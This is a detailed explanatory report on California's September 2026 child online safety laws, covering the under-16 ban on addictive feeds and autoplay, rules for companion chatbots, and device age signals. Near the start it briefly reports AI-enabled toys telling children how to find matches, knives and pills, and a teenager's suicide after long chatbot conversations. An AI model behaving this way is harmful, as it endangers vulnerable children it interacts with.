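# California's 13 child online safety laws of September 2026

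## The 13 laws and what led to them

On 10 September 2026 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed 13 bills intended to protect people under 18 from harm by social media, artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots and other technology. He signed them at the Bay Area Discovery Museum, a children's museum in Sausalito. Several lawmakers attended, along with Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in 2025 after long exchanges with the chatbot ChatGPT. One of the laws is named after Adam.

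Other incidents contributed to the bills. In *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*, Wiener (2026) describes AI-enabled plush toys that told children how to light matches and find knives and pills. She also cites a survey in which nearly a third of teenagers rated talking with an AI companion at least as satisfying as talking with friends.

The largest change for children under 16 is Assembly Bill (AB) 1709, which bars the social media platforms it covers from giving them "addictive" features, chiefly videos that play automatically and feeds that software ranks using data about the user. Companies can remove those features for users under 16 or bar those users from the service, according to CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in Sacramento. Companion chatbots will by default limit users under 18 to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, according to *California tightens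 child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Nobody may make or sell chatbot toys for children under 16 for four years.

The laws let parents change the chatbot time limits or shut off access entirely for a child under 16. The operator, meaning the company that makes the chatbot available, must tell parents if a child disables the safety settings, according to The American Bazaar's *California Gov. Newsom signs 13 laws targeting social media, AI risks* (2026). But parents can no longer consent to an addictive feed on behalf of a child under 16, a choice California gave them only in 2024.

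Most of the new work falls on companies. Platforms must determine a user's age before turning on the restricted features. Chatbot operators must assess risks to children, submit to independent audits and, according to CalMatters, alert parents when the system detects a threat of self-harm. A large social media company whose carelessness injures a child faces damages of up to $1 million per child, or three times the child's actual losses if that is more. Newsom said he put the burden on companies because parents "can't compete with the engineering". The older approach gave families settings and consent forms and left the rest to them.

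### The laws in the package

News reports, legal notes and legislative records give the bill numbers of seven of the 13 laws. Xinhua, citing the governor's office, lists the rest by subject, and a subject may not match exactly one bill. Each law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless its text sets another date. Names in brackets are the legislators who wrote or helped write the bill.

| Law or subject | Effect |
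|---|---|
| AB 1709 (Lowenthal) | Bars covered platforms from providing addictive features to users under 16; creates an e-Safety Advisory Commission |
| AB 2 (Lowenthal) | Makes social media platforms with more than $100 million in annual gross revenue liable for statutory damages when a failure of ordinary care injures a child |
| SB 1119, "Adam's Law" (Padilla, Bauer-Kahan) | Sets safety duties for operators of companion chatbots that children use |
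| SB 867 (Padilla) | Bans for four years the manufacture and sale of toys with companion chatbots for children under 16 |
| AB 2246 | Replaces the state's 2022 design code for online products that children are likely to use |
| AB 2071 (Hoover) | Orders a state plan, due by 1 January 2028, to expand the teaching of digital wellness |
| AB 2298 | Requires teaching in digital literacy |
| Age assurance (probably AB 1856) | Expands and revises the state's rules on checking ages |
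| Student data (probably AB 1159) | Sets rules on data about pupils |
| School-issued devices | Sets rules on electronic devices that schools give to pupils |
| Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) | Expands companies' duties to act on such material |
| AI-generated abuse material | Extends existing protections to altered or AI-generated images of people under 18 in sexual conduct |

Accounts differ on the number of bills. Liu and Alajaji (2026) count 12 in *Governor Newsom Signs Student-Backed Digital Literacy Bills Alongside Misguided Bans*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Xinhua, CalMatters and The American Bazaar all count 13, and Xinhua's report draws on the governor's office, so 13 is the better figure.

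Some summaries of the individual laws are also inaccurate. Liu and Alajaji describe AB 2071 and AB 2298 together as requiring that children learn digital literacy, which overstates AB 2071. CalMatters' *AB 2071* (2026), a page in the newsroom's database of bills, shows that the act requires the state Department of Education to write a plan, which falls short of requiring lessons. MLex's *California governor signs state's Age-Appropriate Design Code into law* (2026) attributes the ban on addictive features to the new design code, AB 2246, but the ban is in AB 1709. AB 2246 requires businesses to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms to children, and it applies well beyond social media.

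Two AI laws from the same week, SB 813 and AB 1405, are not part of the package, although some reports group them with it. Newsom signed them on 9 September, the day before the museum ceremony, and neither is about children. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set requirements for choosing and regulating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI models. AB 1405 has the same agency set up a registry of AI auditors. ABC News' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026) adds that the auditors must be financially independent of the businesses they audit, and that Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, supported both bills. The two laws may still matter for Adam's Law, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. The law firm Wiley's alert *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant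 AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) describes AB 1405 as covering people and organizations that offer or conduct AI audits, a description broad enough to include the firms that will audit chatbots under Adam's Law.

### How a bill becomes law in California, and who enforces it

California's Legislature has two houses, the Assembly and the Senate, and sits in two-year sessions. Bills are numbered in order of introduction and keep their numbers for the whole session, so AB 2 dates from the start of the 2025–2026 session and AB 1709 from much later. Both houses must pass a bill in identical form before it goes to the governor. If the governor neither signs nor vetoes it by the deadline, it becomes law. The Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house.

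After a bill is approved, the Secretary of State files it and gives it a chapter number. AB 1709 is Chapter 183 of the Statutes of 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 2071* (2026) lists AB 2071 as Chapter 186. Only the chaptered text is law. Earlier versions can differ from it a great deal, so a summary of one may misstate the law. CalMatters' *AB 1709* (2026) reproduces the stages of AB 1709, which began only as a statement that the Legislature intended to set a minimum age for social media accounts, became a ban on accounts for anyone under 16, and ended as a ban on particular features for the same age group.

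A California law usually takes effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs it. Urgency measures and those on tax or the budget apply as soon as they are signed, according to CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce. A bill may also set its own date for some or all of its duties. For example, Newsom signed the Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, in October 2025, but its requirement that apps ask a phone's operating system or app store for the user's age range begins on 1 January 2027.

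Some of the laws leave details to be decided later. AB 1709, for example, lets the attorney general write regulations that add to the list of addictive features and change which platforms the law covers, without another vote in the Legislature.

A statute also sets who can take an offender to court. Some laws reserve that power to public officials, who in California are the attorney general and local public prosecutors such as district attorneys. Others let the injured person sue, which lawyers call a private right of action. This affects who chooses the cases and who receives the money. Under AB 1709, only the attorney general or a local public prosecutor can bring a case, and the sanction is a civil penalty, which a court orders the company to pay to the government. AB 2246 also leaves enforcement to public officials, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026), a law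 firm's review of the session.

Under AB 2, a court can award damages of up to $1 million to the person harmed. This is compensation, although news reports often call the maximum a "penalty". The statute sets the amount, so the claimant need not prove the exact size of the loss. Parents who discover that a platform still serves their 13-year-old an endless stream of autoplaying videos cannot sue under AB 1709 themselves, though they can complain to the attorney general. If their child has been harmed, they can sue under AB 2, but they must prove that the company failed to take ordinary care and that this failure caused the injury, which is much harder than proving that a platform has a particular feature.

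### Feeds and companion chatbots

A feed is the stream of posts a user sees on opening a social media app. The simplest feeds show posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. Most large platforms now use software that gathers posts, many from accounts the user doesn't follow, and estimates from the user's past behavior how likely they are to watch, like or share each one. The posts with the highest estimates appear first. The software then uses the user's response, including pausing over a video for a few seconds, to make later estimates.

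California law calls a feed an "addictive feed" if it selects or ranks posts using data about the user. The term applies whether or not a given user has trouble putting the phone down. These feeds usually come with infinite scroll, which loads more posts whenever the user nears the bottom of the page, and autoplay, which starts the next video without a tap. AB 1709 defines addictive features as ones "intended to maximize engagement that foreseeably lead to compulsive use". It names addictive feeds and autoplay, and allows regulations to add others. News reports tend to list infinite scroll first.

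Companion chatbots raise a different worry, because the child is talking to the product. Current chatbots run on language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce fitting replies to what users write. California law treats a chatbot as a companion chatbot if it holds human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs. Because the definition depends on what the system can do, it can also cover products that aren't sold as virtual friends. Adam Raine spent months talking to ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant that people also use for homework and computer code. The definition excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service. Another 2026 law, AB 1609, covers those bots and requires very large businesses to let customers reach a human being.

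Adam's Law requires operators to turn off "persistent conversational memory" by default for minors, The American Bazaar reports. This memory lets a system store details from earlier conversations and bring up a user's troubles or a friend's name days later, which is part of what makes it feel like a companion.

### From the 2022 design code to the 2026 session

Much of the package repairs or extends existing California laws. In 2022 Newsom signed AB 2273, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which required businesses to consider children's interests when designing online products. The California Governor's Office promised companies "clear rules of the road" in *Governor Newsom Signs First-in-Nation Bill Protecting Children's Online Data and Privacy* (2022). Years of litigation followed, and AB 2246 now replaces the act.

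In 2024, California enacted SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, which restricted addictive feeds for minors unless a parent agreed. It also barred platforms from sending minors notifications during school hours and late at night (California Governor's Office, 2024). A separate law that year restricted smartphone use in schools.

A larger group of bills followed in October 2025. The California Governor's Office said in *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (2025) that they would add age verification, procedures for dealing with suicide and self-harm, and warnings about social media and chatbots. They included AB 1043, on age ranges, and SB 243, the state's first law on companion chatbots. Newsom vetoed a stricter chatbot bill, AB 1064, which would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could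 guarantee certain protections. James Steyer, head of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, blamed the technology lobby for the veto and vowed to get the bill signed the following year, according to Contra Costa News' *Governor signs social media warning label and nudification legislation* (2025).

AB 56, one of the October 2025 laws, requires health warnings on social media, like those on cigarette packets. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote the law. From 1 January 2027, platforms must show users under 18 a notice that cites the Surgeon General, the federal government's leading spokesperson on public health. The notice must say that social media may benefit some young people but is linked to significant harm to mental health and "has not been proven safe for young users". JURIST's *California governor signs law requiring social media to put health warning labels* reports that the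 notice must appear when the user first opens the app, again after three hours of use, and at least once an hour after that.

AB 56 doesn't change the feed itself. A 15-year-old can dismiss the warning and keep scrolling, and the first reminder appears only after three hours on the app, already a large part of the day. AB 1709 goes further and takes the feed away. The two laws will operate side by side because the warning covers everyone under 18, while the ban covers only those under 16. Users aged 16 and 17 will see the warning but can still have the ranked feed with the parental consent that the 2024 act requires.

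Court cases added pressure during 2026. Judges had consolidated thousands of lawsuits against companies including Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), TikTok and Snapchat. Many alleged that the companies had designed their platforms to encourage compulsive use. In August, as a trial began, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion (CalMatters gives $17 billion) to settle a case by California and 28 other states.

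The Legislature finished its session on 31 August with a rush of votes. CalMatters' record for AB 2071 shows about one minute of discussion on the Assembly floor that day. Dinzeo (2026), in *California passes slate of bills advancing child online-safety push*, judged that the state's effort had entered "a more mature phase", with lawmakers applying lessons from earlier statutes and the litigation over them. Several of the bills support that reading. AB 1709 withdraws the 2024 consent option for users under 16, the new design code drops the impact assessments that a federal appeals court had found unconstitutional, and Adam's Law builds on the 2025 chatbot law. AB 2 and the ban on chatbot toys had less earlier law to correct.

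Newsom signed the package 20 days before his 30 September deadline to decide. At the museum he complained that Congress and the president had failed to act, and said that California would lead the nation again, though "the bar is pretty damn low".

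## The ban on addictive features for users under 16

Starting 1 January 2027, AB 1709 bans addictive feeds and autoplay for California residents under 16. According to Meta's complaint, filed on 4 November 2026 and summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Meta v. Bonta* (2026), the attorney general, Rob Bonta, had not yet added any other feature to the ban. Google and TikTok also sued to stop the act before it takes effect.

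### How it builds on the 2024 act

The three main parts of SB 976, the 2024 act, are limits on personalized feeds, default settings for other features of a minor's account, and age checks, according to the federal appeals court for California in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*. Until the end of 2026, the feed limits apply only when a platform actually knows that a user is a minor. EPIC (the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group) explains that companies must then estimate users' ages by methods that the attorney general sets.

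AB 1709 repeats SB 976's definition of an addictive feed almost word for word but omits the clause that lets parents consent. Both acts apply to a 15-year-old, so a parent's consent is no longer enough to allow such a feed. Only SB 976 applies to 16- and 17-year-olds.

AB 1709's autoplay ban doesn't cover 16- and 17-year-olds, but SB 976 restricts some autoplay for them. The definition the two laws share exempts videos from accounts a user follows only if the videos don't play automatically. A 17-year-old therefore needs parental consent to get a stream of videos that play automatically, even from creators she chose.

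Other parts of SB 976 have done worse in court than its feed rule. A federal district court blocked the act's limits on notifications at the end of 2024. The appeals court later found that the rule against showing minors a post's "like" count was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*. In August 2026, the trial judge refused to block the feed rule (Davila, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Google and Meta were still asking the appeals court to block it in September, according to MediaPost's *California Battles Google, Meta Over Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

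### The platforms and features covered

The signed text, which CalMatters reproduces, defines a covered platform as any website or app that offers an addictive feature as "a significant part of the service". Social media platforms are the main example, but the definition isn't limited to them. It has no minimum size, although a court must consider a platform's size when it sets a penalty.

The ban exempts two kinds of service: sites where users interact only to buy and sell or to review products, businesses, events or places, and services with a feed mainly for cloud storage, such as a photo backup app. YouTube is not exempt. Some people had questioned whether it was social media, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026) says it is, both under the state's definition and in ordinary usage.

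Under the full definition, an addictive feed contains several items that users made or shared. It's enough that the software chooses or ranks them "in whole or in part" by information about the user or the user's device, so one stored detail can turn a plain list into an addictive feed. The act then exempts seven cases, which a platform may combine:

- The information doesn't stay linked to the user or device and doesn't concern the user's earlier activity with other people's posts.
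- The information consists of search terms that don't stay linked to the user or device.
- The information consists of privacy or accessibility settings, technical details of the device, or signals about whether the user is a minor.
- The user expressly asked for the item or its creator, or asked to block it or move it up or down. No other data about the user may affect the choice, and audio and video may not start by themselves.
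- The items are private messages.
- The item is the next one in an existing series from the same source, and doesn't start by itself.
- The platform has to select or rank the items in order to comply with the act.

The act does not define autoplay, so it is unclear whether the term covers apps like TikTok, where each clip starts as soon as the user swipes to it. A company could argue that the swipe is an instruction to play, but such a clip does play automatically in the ordinary sense, and the act does not limit the term to videos that start without any touch of the screen. The attorney general could settle the question by regulation, and otherwise a court will have to.

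The opening words of the definition are also ambiguous. They describe the listed features as "psychologically exploitative" and "intended to maximize engagement", and a company might argue that prosecutors must prove this about its own feed. The more natural reading is that lawmakers were explaining why they listed these features, and that any addictive feed or autoplay counts.

### What a 15-year-old can see on a video app

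Suppose a 15-year-old in Fresno opens a video app in January 2027, and the app has established her age.

| Part of the app | Under AB 1709 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clips from accounts she follows, newest first | Legal if she starts each clip herself | She asked for these creators, and the time of posting isn't information about her |
| Clips recommended from her viewing history | Illegal | This is an addictive feed |
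| Autoplay | Illegal | The act lists it by name, whoever chose the clip |
| Infinite scroll | Legal for now | The act doesn't list it, but the attorney general could add it |
| Search results | Legal if the app ranks them by the words she typed and doesn't keep those words linked to her | Such search terms are exempt |
| Notifications | Legal for now | The act doesn't list them, and the limits in SB 976 are tied up in court |

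An app may show a user under 16 a list of the accounts they follow, as long as it doesn't change the order. If it moves one creator to the top because the user watches that creator most, it is using viewing history, and the list becomes an addictive feed. The list also becomes an addictive feed if the clips play automatically.

The app can still make recommendations that use no information about the user, such as staff picks or a page of the day's most-watched clips that is the same for every visitor. If she selects "football" when she signs up and the app stores her answer, a football feed based on it seems to be illegal, because the exemption for requests covers particular items and creators but not topics. She can instead type "football" into the search box each time.

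The act does not define infinite scroll as an addictive feature, because the Legislature removed it from the bill in July. News reports get this feature wrong more often than any other. Lecher (2026), in *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*, includes it among the features the act defines as addictive, and so does KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026), written the day after the vote. The act mentions infinite scroll only in its opening findings, where lawmakers list it, along with notifications, among the designs that keep people on a platform. A platform may legally show a user under 16 a page that keeps loading posts from accounts they follow until they have seen them all.

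### The choice for companies

A company that turns off addictive features for users under 16 doesn't need to build a separate children's app. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff expected users of all ages to share one platform, with some features unavailable to the youngest users.

A company that excludes users under 16 instead must delete their accounts and the personal information linked to those accounts. The act does not provide a way for children to download their posts first or recover their accounts at 16.

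The age check applies to adults too. The platform relies first on the age signal from the user's device and otherwise on the method required under SB 976. A platform could therefore start everyone on the plain version and add the ranked feed once it determines that a user is at least 16. Adults who refuse the check would stay on the plain version. A company could also avoid the act by dropping the features for all users or reducing them until they were no longer a significant part of the service, but for the largest platforms that would mean giving up the core of the product.

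The act also requires "reasonable measures" to keep the features from users under 16. The maximum civil penalty is $25,000 per affected minor for a negligent violation and $50,000 for a knowing one. A platform that negligently left autoplay on for 1,000 users under 16 could owe up to $25 million. The court must consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted and whether the company tried in good faith to comply.

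### From an account ban to a feature ban

The bill changed late from banning accounts to banning features, as the successive versions on the CalMatters page show. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, the bill's author, proposed the account ban on 19 March 2026 without defining a covered platform or filling in the penalties. In April he added definitions, an advisory commission and the dollar amounts.

The April version defined addictive features far more broadly than the act does. It covered notifications, endless scrolling, addictive feeds and autoplay, along with their "functional equivalents" and any feature that learns from a user's behavior to prolong use. The broad definition had little effect at that stage, because the account ban applied only to platforms with an addictive feed. The Assembly passed this version on 28 May by 76 votes to none.

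Several groups that wanted tighter rules for social media disliked the account ban. EPIC (2026) told the chair of the Senate privacy committee in a letter of 18 June that it would support the bill if lawmakers amended it. The group feared that a ban on minors would fail in practice, and that courts would strike it down and set a precedent that would harm other child safety laws. Lowenthal agreed to changes before the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on 30 June, and the new text appeared on 9 July.

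The July text allowed users under 16 to keep accounts without addictive features. It cut the list of those features to the current two, plus any the attorney general adds, and removed the bill's own limits on how platforms may use and store age-check data. In September, EPIC (2026) welcomed the final bill, which it said had begun as a complete ban and now regulated design.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's draft amendments would have limited the act to social media platforms unless the attorney general extended it. The July text and the signed act both kept the wording that also covers other websites and apps, so the committee's description makes the act seem narrower than it is.

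### The argument that it is still a ban

After the July amendments, the Electronic Frontier Foundation called the bill "still a ban on social media access for youth under 16". It reasoned that a minor could keep an account only if the platform removed the features the bill calls addictive. Industry groups, including the trade association TechNet, had also complained that the bill "completely cuts off access".

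The signed text expressly lets users under 16 hold accounts, and nothing in it stops them from following people, searching, posting or sending messages. If a platform switches off the addictive features, these users lose one way of choosing and playing videos but can still watch them.

However, EFF is right about platforms that exclude users under 16. The company makes that choice, and a 14-year-old can't insist on an account without the addictive features. The effect will also vary by app. Someone who uses Instagram to keep up with classmates may hardly miss the recommendations, but TikTok would be a very different product without its recommended stream. A child who had never followed anyone would open it to a list of popular clips or an empty page.

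Lowenthal replied to the charge before the amendments, on a question-and-answer page that says the bill "won't even cut kids off from all social media applications" because it restricts only platforms with addictive design. This was a weak reply when the bill would have denied a child an Instagram account, but it is better now that she can have one if Meta offers it without the addictive features. Opponents can still quote the old aim, because the Legislature's findings in the signed act defend "a minimum age requirement for social media use" and Lowenthal's statement in the Senate's final analysis describes the bill as a minimum age for accounts.

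EFF's complaint about breadth is stronger when applied to the kinds of service covered. Until July, the bill covered only services with an addictive feed, which must consist of items that users made or shared. That left out services that stream only their own films. The bill now covers services with any addictive feature, including autoplay, which isn't limited to items from users. A film or television service that automatically starts the next episode might therefore qualify, if a court considered autoplay a significant part of what it offers. Nothing in the committee papers suggests that lawmakers had such services in mind, and the Senate committee's published draft amendment would have excluded them. The attorney general also has broad power to add features, so Bonta or a successor could bring back infinite scroll and notifications, which the Legislature took out.

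### Personalization as a filter

Meta objects that turning off personalization removes a protection, because personalization also filters what teenagers see. Google described such a filter in more detail when it sued over SB 976 in 2025. PPC Land's *Google and Meta sue California over social media age restrictions law* reports that YouTube limits teenagers' repeated exposure to videos it considers potentially harmful in quantity, such as those that compare physical features or idealize certain body types. In its suit over AB 1709, Google argues that the act would frustrate its efforts to give under-16s "safe, responsible, and enriching experiences", Lecher reports.

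The act allows much of this filtering. Because signals about whether a user is a minor are exempt, a platform can keep violent or sexual videos away from every user it identifies as under 18. It can also remove material for everyone, or block a creator at a teenager's request. But it apparently can't hold back an eleventh dieting video because a girl has already watched ten, since that decision relies on her viewing history. The objection is sound to that extent. However, recommendation software uses the same history to find her the first ten, so without it the app has less need to hold videos back. Some risk would remain, since she could follow dieting accounts or the videos could simply be popular.

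Meta also argues that its own limits for teenagers, including a two-hour limit, are a better alternative to the ban. *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban* (Rijo, 2026) points out that many of those limits come from Meta's August settlement with California. KALW reports that Meta agreed in the settlement to changes similar to those in AB 1709. The settlement makes it harder for Meta to present the limits as voluntary, but it may also help the company argue that the state already has much of what it wanted and doesn't need the act, at least for Meta's apps.

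### The e-Safety Advisory Commission

AB 1709 also creates a seven-member e-Safety Advisory Commission. The governor appoints four members, and the Senate's president pro tempore (its leader), the speaker of the Assembly and the attorney general appoint one each. The law calls for expertise in areas such as pediatrics, child psychology, platform design, education and advocacy for marginalized young people. At least one member must have worked on LGBTQ+ civil rights or on state policy for LGBTQ+ youth. Members receive expenses but no pay and can serve for up to eight consecutive years. Whoever appointed a member can remove them at any time.

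The commission may advise state government on how well age checks work and how they affect privacy, on harmful design features, on companies' safety practices, and on regulations under AB 1709. It may also collect the views of users and parents, study how age restrictions affect different groups of young people, and advise on safe online communities for isolated LGBTQ+ youth. The only thing it must do is report to the Legislature and the governor by 1 January each year, including any changes to the law that it recommends. The act sets no deadline for appointing members. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the first realistic date for a report is 1 January 2028.

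The commission has no power to investigate a company, demand documents, impose a penalty or write a rule. Lawmakers reduced its role during the summer. In earlier versions of the bill, it would have advised the attorney general on enforcement and reported on how many companies were complying, and the attorney general would have adopted regulations "in consultation" with it. Senate Appropriations Committee staff warned that such a body might conflict with the attorney general's enforcement and litigation. On 13 August the committee made the commission "purely advisory" and provided that no state agency is bound by its advice or responsible for it.

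The same amendments dropped a clause that would have barred anyone with a financial interest in a regulated company from serving on the commission. Members are instead subject to the Political Reform Act of 1974, the state's general conflict-of-interest law for officials. The attorney general can now decide whether to add infinite scroll to the list of addictive features without consulting the commission.

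## How platforms and apps must find out a user's age

The ban on addictive features works only if a platform can tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. Platforms must rely first on the device's age signal, which the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043 of 2025) creates. Whoever sets up the device types in the age, and the act doesn't require anyone to check it. When there is no signal, platforms must use the SB 976 age check, but the state hasn't finished the rules for it.

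### The signal from the device

The system has four steps, according to the original text of the act, which GovBuddy's *AB 1043* (2025) reproduces:

1. The person who sets up a new phone, tablet or computer enters the birth date or age of its main user. The act calls this person the account holder, who must be an adult or the parent or guardian of a younger user.
2. The operating system, such as Apple's iOS or Google's Android, turns the entry into one of four ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and 18 or over.
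3. When the user downloads and opens an app, the app's developer must request the range from the operating system or the app store.
4. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal.

The last step matters because some privacy rules apply only when a company knows that a user is a child, which gives companies a reason not to ask. The California Consumer Privacy Act, for example, bars a business from selling the personal information of a user it knows is under 16 without consent, which must come from a parent if the child is under 13. The maker of a puzzle game that receives the answer "13 to 15" can no longer claim not to know that the user is under 16. Lawmakers chose the age ranges to match that act, according to *AB 1043 (Wicks)* (2025), the California State Assembly's analysis for the final vote.

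The developer receives the range but not the birth date. Operating system companies may send only the minimum information the act requires, and neither they nor developers may share the signal for other purposes. However, developers may request the range again from time to time, and one that asked every day could learn the day a user turned 16, and therefore her date of birth.

Developers must treat the signal as the main evidence of age unless they have "clear and convincing" information that it is wrong, in which case they must rely on that information. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. Operating system companies and app stores that try in good faith to comply aren't liable for a wrong signal.

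The rules are weaker for devices already in use. Operating system companies have until 1 July 2027, six months after the ban on addictive features begins, to offer the age question on devices set up before 2027. Developers have the same deadline to request signals for most apps that users have already installed. The act "requires" an age when someone sets up a new device, but on an older one the company need only provide a screen that "allows" the account holder to enter it. A child who got her phone in 2025 may therefore never have a signal.

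### What AB 1856 changed

The Legislature used AB 1856, the age-checking bill in the package, to rewrite AB 1043 before that act took effect. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote both bills. Newsom approved AB 1856 with the rest of the package on 10 September 2026, and it is Chapter 184. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) has the signed text, but the summary at the top of the page describes an earlier version.

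AB 1043 had defined a "user" as a child who is the main user of a device, which made little sense because the act also had an age range for adults. AB 1856 deletes that definition, so the age question at set-up now clearly applies to everyone. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, had complained in *California's Digital Age Assurance Act should make age disclosure voluntary* that operating system companies were already reading the act this way. It wanted parents to be free to decline, but the signed text doesn't give them that choice.

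The other main changes are:

- App stores must request the signal from the operating system and pass it to developers who ask.
- Nobody may request a signal unless this act or another law requires it.
- Companies may not prompt a user to change the age on the device.
- Developers that try in good faith to comply gain protection from liability for wrong signals.
- Developers needn't request the signal again at every login.
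- Companies and volunteers that distribute an operating system under an open-source license don't have to provide a signal.

The bill also addresses shared household accounts, which streaming services had raised as a problem, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026). Under the signed text, what an account holder tells a service about a profile user's age can count as clear and convincing information. If a mother's tablet signals that its user is an adult, but she has told a film service that one profile belongs to her nine-year-old, the service must treat the person using that profile as nine.

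Lawmakers dropped the most disputed part of the bill, a spring proposal to extend the signal to web browsers and websites. The Appropriations Committee's analysis described this as a system for sites that other laws already require to check ages, while EFF's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026) warned that "all web browsers and websites" would have to collect ages. The bill versions recorded by CalMatters (2026) show that browser companies and website operators were added and later removed. Alajaji (2026), in *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law*, welcomed the removal in July. The removal protects people who browse without an account, but it leaves websites without a signal of their own.

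### What each law requires

| Law | Age that matters | First source | If there is no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1709 (addictive features) | 16 | Device signal | The SB 976 age check |
| SB 976 (feeds and notifications) | 18 | Device signal, under the proposed rules | A reasonable determination that the user is an adult, or a parent's consent |
| SB 1119 (companion chatbots) | 18 | Device signal | The SB 976 age check, or child protections for every user |
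| AB 2246 (design code) | 18 | Device signal | Children's privacy protections for every user |

Under AB 1709, a platform that receives an age signal can rely on it unless it has strong evidence that the signal is wrong. If the platform can't verify a user's age this way, it must use the SB 976 check, according to the signed text that GovBuddy reproduces.

That check is poorly suited to AB 1709 because it establishes whether a user is an adult, while AB 1709's age threshold is 16. A 17-year-old whose device sends no signal should fail the adult test, and the platform couldn't tell her from a 15-year-old unless its method also gave an actual age. A cautious company would then withhold a ranked feed that she could legally have with a parent's consent. The attorney general has the power to fix this by regulation.

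SB 1119, Adam's Law, sets its age threshold at 18, so the SB 976 check suits it better. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators can also skip the age check and give every user the protections meant for children. They may then change the default settings that parents control only if they actually know the user isn't a child. An adult who won't reveal her age to such a service would have to accept the one-hour limit on each session. Operators must choose one of these options starting on 1 January 2027, six months before most of the act's other safety duties begin, even if they don't admit children.

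AB 2246 lets a business estimate children's ages through the device system or give everyone the privacy protections meant for children. The text in CalMatters (2026) mistakenly cites the subdivision of AB 1043 that used to set out developers' duties. AB 1856 moved those duties, and the cited subdivision now only limits what operating system companies may share. The California State Assembly's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026) describes the plan as using the device system, so a court would probably overlook the mistake. A business that doesn't want to rely on a court doing so can give everyone the children's protections.

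### The unfinished rules under SB 976

The California Department of Justice proposed rules for the SB 976 age check in May 2026. Its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) would let companies choose their own methods but calls for ones that they can test and whose accuracy they can state in numbers. Companies would have to publish a report that includes how well their method identifies minors, let users appeal, and take steps against evasion. A company that identifies a user as a minor in its app would also have to treat that user as a minor on its website. The notice doesn't set a minimum accuracy. Its estimate of the average first-year cost of age checks is $82,707 for companies with the largest possible user base.

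Under the proposed regulations, a user's own statement of age isn't enough by itself, according to a law firm's summary, Jones Day's *California Attorney General Publishes Proposed Regulations Implementing Social Media Addiction Law* (2026). But the California Department of Justice's proposed text treats an age signal from a device as actual knowledge, so a company that receives an adult signal need not check further. The rules would therefore reject an unchecked age typed into a website but accept one typed into a phone. The distinction can be defended for young children, because parents often set up their phones, whereas a child fills in a website's form alone. *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes parents as the people who will configure the signal. The argument is weaker for teenagers who buy or reset their own phones.

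The rules aren't final. The California Department of Justice is still reviewing public comments, according to its web page *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). The Office of Administrative Law, which checks state regulations, then has 30 working days to review them. The statute applies from 1 January 2027 whether or not the rules are final, so companies may have to make a "reasonable determination" before they know what the state considers reasonable.

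SB 976 lets companies use age-check data to comply with it or with another applicable law. But the proposed rule mentions only compliance with SB 976, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out in *FPF Submits Comments to Inform California Children's Social Media Protections Rulemaking Process*. AB 1709 and SB 1119 both depend on the SB 976 check, so a platform could be unsure whether it may use the same data to comply with them.

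### A 14-year-old on three screens

Suppose a father in Sacramento buys his 14-year-old daughter a phone in January 2027 and enters her true birth date. She installs a video app. The developer requests the signal, receives "13 to 15" and must leave out the ranked feed and autoplay. The signal changes on her 16th birthday, but the developer may learn this later because it doesn't have to request the signal at every login. If her father had entered only "14", the phone couldn't calculate when she turned 16.

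If she instead sets up the phone herself and claims to be 20, the app receives an adult signal. The developer must accept that signal unless it has clear evidence that she is younger, which a new account is unlikely to provide.

The family also shares a laptop, which the father registered in his own name. The signal describes a device's "primary user", so the laptop sends an adult signal whoever uses it. If his daughter downloads the app there and opens a new account, the platform will treat her as an adult. AB 1856 protects companies from liability under the age-signal act when someone else uses a shared device, but not from liability under AB 1709. If she instead logs in on the laptop to the account she uses on her phone, the platform has two conflicting signals. The act doesn't rank them, but a "13 to 15" signal already attached to her account is good evidence that the user isn't her father.

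Next she opens the platform's website in a browser. The browser is an app, so its developer receives the signal, but may not pass it to the site for a purpose the act doesn't require. If she logs in on her phone's browser, the platform must treat her as 13 to 15, because under AB 1856 what an app developer knows about a user's age from its app also applies on its website. The wording is less clear about a browser on another device. One clause covers the app developer's website generally, while another mentions logins from the device where the user downloaded the app. The proposed SB 976 rules would help because they require platforms to treat a known minor the same way wherever she logs in.

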